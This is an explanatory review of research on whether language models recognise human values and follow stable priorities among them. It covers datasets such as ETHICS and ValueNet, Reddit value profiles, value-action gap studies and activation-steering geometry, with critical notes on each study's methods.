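*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgements. Many of the examples come in nearly identical pairs. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator. He holds the door with his foot in one example and presses the button to close it in the other. A model that reacts only to the general topic can't tell which action is polite.

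Several workers relabelled each example, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement, so the remaining examples aren't dilemmas. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. A high score therefore shows that a model handles uncontroversial cases, but an agent needs priorities mainly for dilemmas.

ETHICS has about 20,000 ordinary test items and another 18,600 in a "Hard Test". According to *Ethic-BERT* (2025), a later paper that uses the dataset, the Hard Test consists of the items on which two small language models made the largest errors after training on a separate set of examples.

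This makes a drop in scores between the two tests hard to interpret. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering a test with a stronger model lowers the scores of all the fine-tuned models it examined. Some of the remaining items probably require finer moral distinctions, but others may be badly worded or wrongly labelled, since models get those wrong too.

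*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, 2021) presented Delphi, a model trained directly on people's ethical judgements. Delphi had to learn, for instance, that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. The paper reports that Delphi generalised strongly to new situations but was also prone to bias and inconsistency. If a model changes its verdict when only the wording changes, the likely cause is poor recognition of the values at stake, since those values are the same.

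Later models have reduced this problem. GPT-4o-mini, given only written instructions, labelled ValueNet's scenarios better than models trained on them. In Chandak and colleagues' study, rewording the clinical dilemmas changed few of the recommendations. But Chetvergov and colleagues found mix-ups between neighbouring values, so the problem of recognising values isn't solved.

### From scenarios to arguments

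van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, tested whether a model that learns values from one kind of text can find them in another. They trained BERT on ValueNet's scenarios, on the arguments that Kiesel and colleagues had labelled, or on both. The model had to decide whether each of Schwartz's ten values was relevant to a text. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

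| Method | On scenarios | On arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every value as relevant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Look for words from a dictionary of values | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| BERT trained on scenarios | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| BERT trained on arguments | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| BERT trained on both | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The model trained on scenarios did worse than a simple word list when tested on arguments. The model trained on arguments did hardly better than the word list when tested on scenarios. Much of what each model learned from its own dataset did not help on the other.

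This is a failure of recognition, caused partly by differences between the datasets. ValueNet's labels describe an act's effect on a value, while the argument labels describe a possible justification, so the same value name means something slightly different in each dataset. Arguments are also more likely to contain the name of the value they appeal to, which would explain why the word list did so well on them. Training on both kinds of text removed most of the problem, but a developer must first label examples of the new kind.

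### From arguments to Reddit users

Van der Meer and colleagues then applied the model trained on both datasets to 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users. They counted how many of each user's comments involved each value and treated the proportions as the user's priority profile.

To combine the two datasets, they merged ValueNet's "serves" and "thwarts" labels into a single label for relevance. The profiles therefore record which values people talk about, but not whether they support or oppose them. A user who spends years attacking religious customs could get the same high score for tradition as one who spends years defending them.

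Van der Meer and colleagues checked the profiles by mapping which values often occurred together, and found that neighbours on Schwartz's circle, such as achievement and power, tended to be close on the map. However, a model that often confuses neighbouring values could produce the same pattern. Stimulation was among the two most frequent values in all five forums they studied, whereas it came eighth out of ten in Schwartz and Bardi's surveys. Reddit users may be unusually fond of novelty, but the model may also be assigning stimulation to comments that don't express it. The researchers had no value labels for Reddit comments, so they couldn't measure the model's accuracy there.

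They mainly tested whether people who disagree online have less similar profiles. They used pairs of comments that crowd workers had marked as agreeing or disagreeing, from forums on Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter and the two main American parties. For each test they calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a link than if there isn't. A factor above 3 counts as evidence for the link, and one below a third counts as evidence against it.

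The researchers ran 100 tests, varying the forum, the measure of similarity and the minimum number of value-related comments per user. Only six tests gave a factor above 3, and most favoured no link. Five of the six came from the Black Lives Matter forum. The researchers suggest that the link appeared there because its users had the most diverse values, and this forum did have the highest diversity score. But by their formula, the score is higher when profiles are more alike, so if the formula is right, its users were the least diverse.

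In a second experiment, 26 people filled in Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire and said whether they agreed with 22 of the comments. The researchers compared each person's questionnaire profile with the estimated profile of the comment's author. Two tests favoured a link between similar values and agreement, but most were inconclusive, which isn't surprising with so few people. The experiment didn't compare the two kinds of profile for the same person, so it doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate.

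Values may still matter to disagreement despite the weak link. Two people can care equally about nature and still argue about whether a carbon tax works. When van der Meer and colleagues read examples that didn't fit their hypothesis, they found factual exchanges, disagreements with only part of a comment, and profiles based on very little evidence. So the link could be weak because values were recognized poorly, or because someone's general priorities can have little bearing on one particular argument.

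The profiles slightly improved a model that predicted agreement from the comments' text. A summary of the words each user tended to write also improved it, so the gain from the profiles may have come from knowing what people usually discuss.

### New questions and new populations

Some systems are trained to reproduce the range of answers in a population instead of a single consensus. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small language model (one billion parameters) on American survey questions about politics, religion and culture. In one question, 53.8% of people called spending more on education a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest ranked it lower or opposed it. The model learned to assign each of the four answers a probability close to the percentage of people who chose it.

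Jo measured error by how much probability would have to move along the scale of answers, and how far, to match the survey. Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. This reduction may overstate transfer, because a much simpler method achieved more than half of it. Adjusting how spread out the model's probabilities were, by the same amount for every question, reduced the distance to 0.17. This adjustment can't change which answer has the highest probability, so it adds no information about what people think about a particular issue.

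Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others, and nearly every combination improved on the unadjusted model. Some of the largest gains were between related subjects, such as from politics to trust in institutions, which suggests that the model learned something about how opinions are related. But the same caution applies here, because with the unadjusted model as the baseline, part of the gain on every topic may come from better-spread probabilities.

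Training also had side effects. The model trained on survey questions did worse on a test of general knowledge. Another version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, tended to give the set-up of a joke without the punchline.

All of Jo's survey questions came from the same American panel, so these results cover new questions but not new populations. To test transfer between populations, researchers would need to train a model on one group's answers and compare its predictions with another group's answers.

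Researchers could use the nine-language collection of news articles and manifestos to test whether value labels from one culture work in another, by training a classifier on eight languages and testing it on the ninth. Yeste and Rosso's mixed English translations can't be used for this, and neither can Chetvergov and colleagues' Russian texts, whose answer key came from language models. The results would still be hard to interpret, because the language teams differed so much in how consistently they labelled. A low score on German texts could come from the language, the culture or inconsistent labelling.

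### Predicting a model's next choices

A learned order of priorities should predict choices that weren't used to estimate it. Tim, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, tested this on language models. He used requests that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had written to put pairs of values in conflict. For each model, he fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each of 3,302 values, adjusting for requests whose wording favoured one side. To test the scores, he left out a tenth of the comparisons and checked whether scores fitted to the rest predicted them.

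| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. Some of the higher figures probably come from easy comparisons, since the list includes values such as "ethical negligence" that a model will rarely put first. The figures for OpenAI's models may be low because the models have no stable order of values, because their order depends on the subject, or because the AI grader scored their answers inconsistently. Repeating the same requests would help separate these explanations, because a model whose priorities depend on the subject should still answer each request the same way.

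Tim also tested whether the scores carried over to longer conversations. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, one AI system holds a conversation with another, and a grader scores how strongly each value was expressed. He tried 20 pairs of values on four models whose scores had predicted single answers well. The values usually kept the same order, most reliably when the gap between their scores was large. For example, Grok-4's score for "dramatic craft" was 7.10 points above its score for "narrative restraint", which implies a 99.9% chance of choosing dramatic craft. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had the same order but a gap of only 1.73 points, which implies an 85% chance, and its conversations were harder to predict.

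Tim selected pairs on which models had strong preferences and differed from one another, so the pairs weren't typical. The experiment shows that strong priorities can persist when the format changes, but it provides little evidence about weak preferences.

Tim wrote ten requests that a model might or might not refuse and added a reference to one of its favourite values to each, expecting it to refuse less often. He found no general effect. He suggests that training may give models something like hard rules that override their other priorities, which the weighted sum can't represent. But the test was weak, because mentioning a value doesn't put it at stake. One request asked for reasons why women are terrible drivers, and the version meant to appeal to "academic excellence" only added that the writer had probably done well in a calculus exam. Insulting women drivers doesn't serve academic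 excellence, so even a model that valued it highly would have no reason to comply.

### Short answers and long ones

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* compared the priorities models reveal when choosing between two actions with those they reveal when writing at length. The researchers asked models to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those reflecting their most important values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value that tended to appear early counted as a high priority.

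The two orders were weakly correlated. The orders from longer lists were more similar to each other than to the order from lists of five, especially for everyday dilemmas. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences made them somewhat more consistent between short and long answers, but not reliably more consistent between lists of different lengths.

The researchers also had each model write its arguments ten times, which helps explain the weak correlation. Most models ordered the values similarly each time, so their priorities weren't simply random, and the format of the answer seems to matter for them. OLMo-7B was inconsistent even when it repeated the same task, which suggests that it had no stable order.

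The study may exaggerate the effect of format because it ranked the values using different labels for each format. For the short answers, it used GPT-4's original value tags for the two actions, while GPT-4o assigned five values to each written argument. A model could favor the same action for the same reason in both formats and still appear to change its priorities. The models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

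### Stated values and chosen actions

Psychologists call it a "value–action gap" when people's actions don't match their stated values, as when someone who cares about the climate flies on holiday. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for a similar gap in language models. They combined 56 values from Schwartz's work with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion. For each of the 7,392 combinations, they asked a model whether it agreed with the value, and separately had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

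The reported average F1 score is 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, the most consistent model, and 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo. These scores exaggerate the gap between the models, because F1 here measures only how well the two answers match when a model rejects a value, which happens in about 20–30% of cases. The number of mismatches is a better measure of the gap.

| Model | Mismatched answers | Agreed with the value but chose the opposing action | Disagreed with the value but chose the action expressing it |
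|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 626 | 427 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 903 | 203 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 415 | 729 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 19.2% | 36 | 1,385 |

Even the worst model's answers matched about four times in five. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because if a model agreed with 80% of the values and chose 80% of the corresponding actions, 68% of its answers would match even if its answers about values and actions were unrelated.

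Some of the mismatches seem to come from the actions rather than the models. In one example about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and keep everyone to a timetable. Shen and colleagues treat this as a potential threat to human autonomy, but ordinary managers do these things too. In another example, a model endorsed loyalty but was willing to criticise members of its religious group instead of giving them "unwavering support", although a person can value loyalty without supporting friends in everything. These cases show disagreement about which actions express a value, not necessarily a failure to act on one.

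Other differences seem to depend on context. GPT-4o-mini's largest gap for the Philippines was on "choosing own goals", but its gap on that value was small for the United States. Its F1 was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. Changing priorities can't fully explain this, because each comparison used the same country and topic for both answers. The cause may again be poor recognition, with the model less able to identify which actions express a value in the Philippines.

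*Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, offered models six actions of different strengths instead of two. The most common statement was strong agreement with the value (35.8%), but the most common action supported it only mildly (32.1%). Many of these models therefore acted in line with their stated values, but less strongly. A sensible person might do the same, because acting on one value can interfere with others, while only agreeing with it does not.

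Lakerveld then told the models to answer as people with particular cultural and political views. This usually narrowed the gap, especially for people with moderate views. Part of this is automatic, since moderate answers to both questions can't be very far apart. Models had more trouble with people whose views don't usually go together, such as someone who believes in God and supports abortion. For these people, the gap for one model, GPT-OSS 20B, grew from 0.564 to 0.647 on a scale from 0 to 2. An agent could have the same difficulty with any user who doesn't fit a familiar type.

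All of these "actions" are answers to questions, so none of the studies shows whether a model with access to someone's email or bank account would act in line with its answers.

### The value circle inside language models

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity so that it expresses a value more. As the model processes text, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. The simplest method averages these numbers for answers that express the value, then subtracts the average for neutral answers. Adding the difference to the layer's numbers while the model writes shifts its answers towards the value.

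In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used these differences to test whether models represent the relationships in Schwartz's theory. They placed 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity, at equal distances around the circle. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart, so their expected similarity is cos(18°) = 0.95, while that of opposite values is −1. The researchers compared these expected similarities with the similarities between the model's directions for all 190 pairs of values.

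| Method, on Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation before instruction training | Correlation after it |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed internal activity | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Average difference between answers | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference between separated features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Direction optimised to change the output | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The best method first separates the model's activity into features that are easier to interpret. Its results partly matched the circle, with a correlation of 0.51. Larger models in the same family matched the circle better, but instruction training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, weakened the match.

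Some of the match could come from the texts, because most examples were based on the Touché23-ValueEval arguments, nearly all of which have several value labels. An argument labelled as both caring and concern for all people can help define both directions and make them more alike. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with only one label, the correlations fell but remained statistically significant. They found much the same pattern after paraphrasing all the examples, so particular wordings don't explain it.

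Methods that reproduced the circle better also tended to raise related values and lower opposed ones when used to steer a model towards a particular value. Directions optimised for the output raised the chosen value about as well, but their effects on other values were hard to predict, which a developer who tested only the chosen value wouldn't notice.

The study concerns recognition, not priorities, and it suggests that models learn some of the relationships between values as well as their names.

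### When priorities depend on context

Tim warns that language models' priorities may depend on context, as Schwartz expects people's to. The weighted sum can allow for this if each context has its own weights:

score(*a*, *c*) = *w*₁(*c*) × *g*₁(*a*) + *w*₂(*c*) × *g*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₘ(*c*) × *g*ₘ(*a*)

where *c* is the context, such as work or friendship, and *w*₁(*c*) is the weight of value 1 in that context.

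Suppose the user from the start of this section weighs honesty at 0.7 and kindness at 0.3 among friends, and the other way round at work. When the two values conflict as they did over the friend's novel, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she will be blunt 69% of the time with friends and 31% of the time with colleagues. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both situations but doesn't record which is which, she will appear blunt half the time. The best single profile is then 0.5 for each value, and an agent using it would treat her as undecided, although she has clear priorities in both settings.

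Recording the context solves that problem but requires more data. Ten values and five contexts give 50 weights to estimate instead of ten. One compromise is to start with a general profile and change the weights for a context only when there are enough choices from that context to justify it.

Researchers could test whether such changes are needed by asking the same people about comparable conflicts at home and at work, then repeating the questions a few weeks later. If someone's answers about work match each other but differ from her answers about home, her priorities depend on context. If her answers about work differ from each other as much as they differ from those about home, extra weights would only fit noise.
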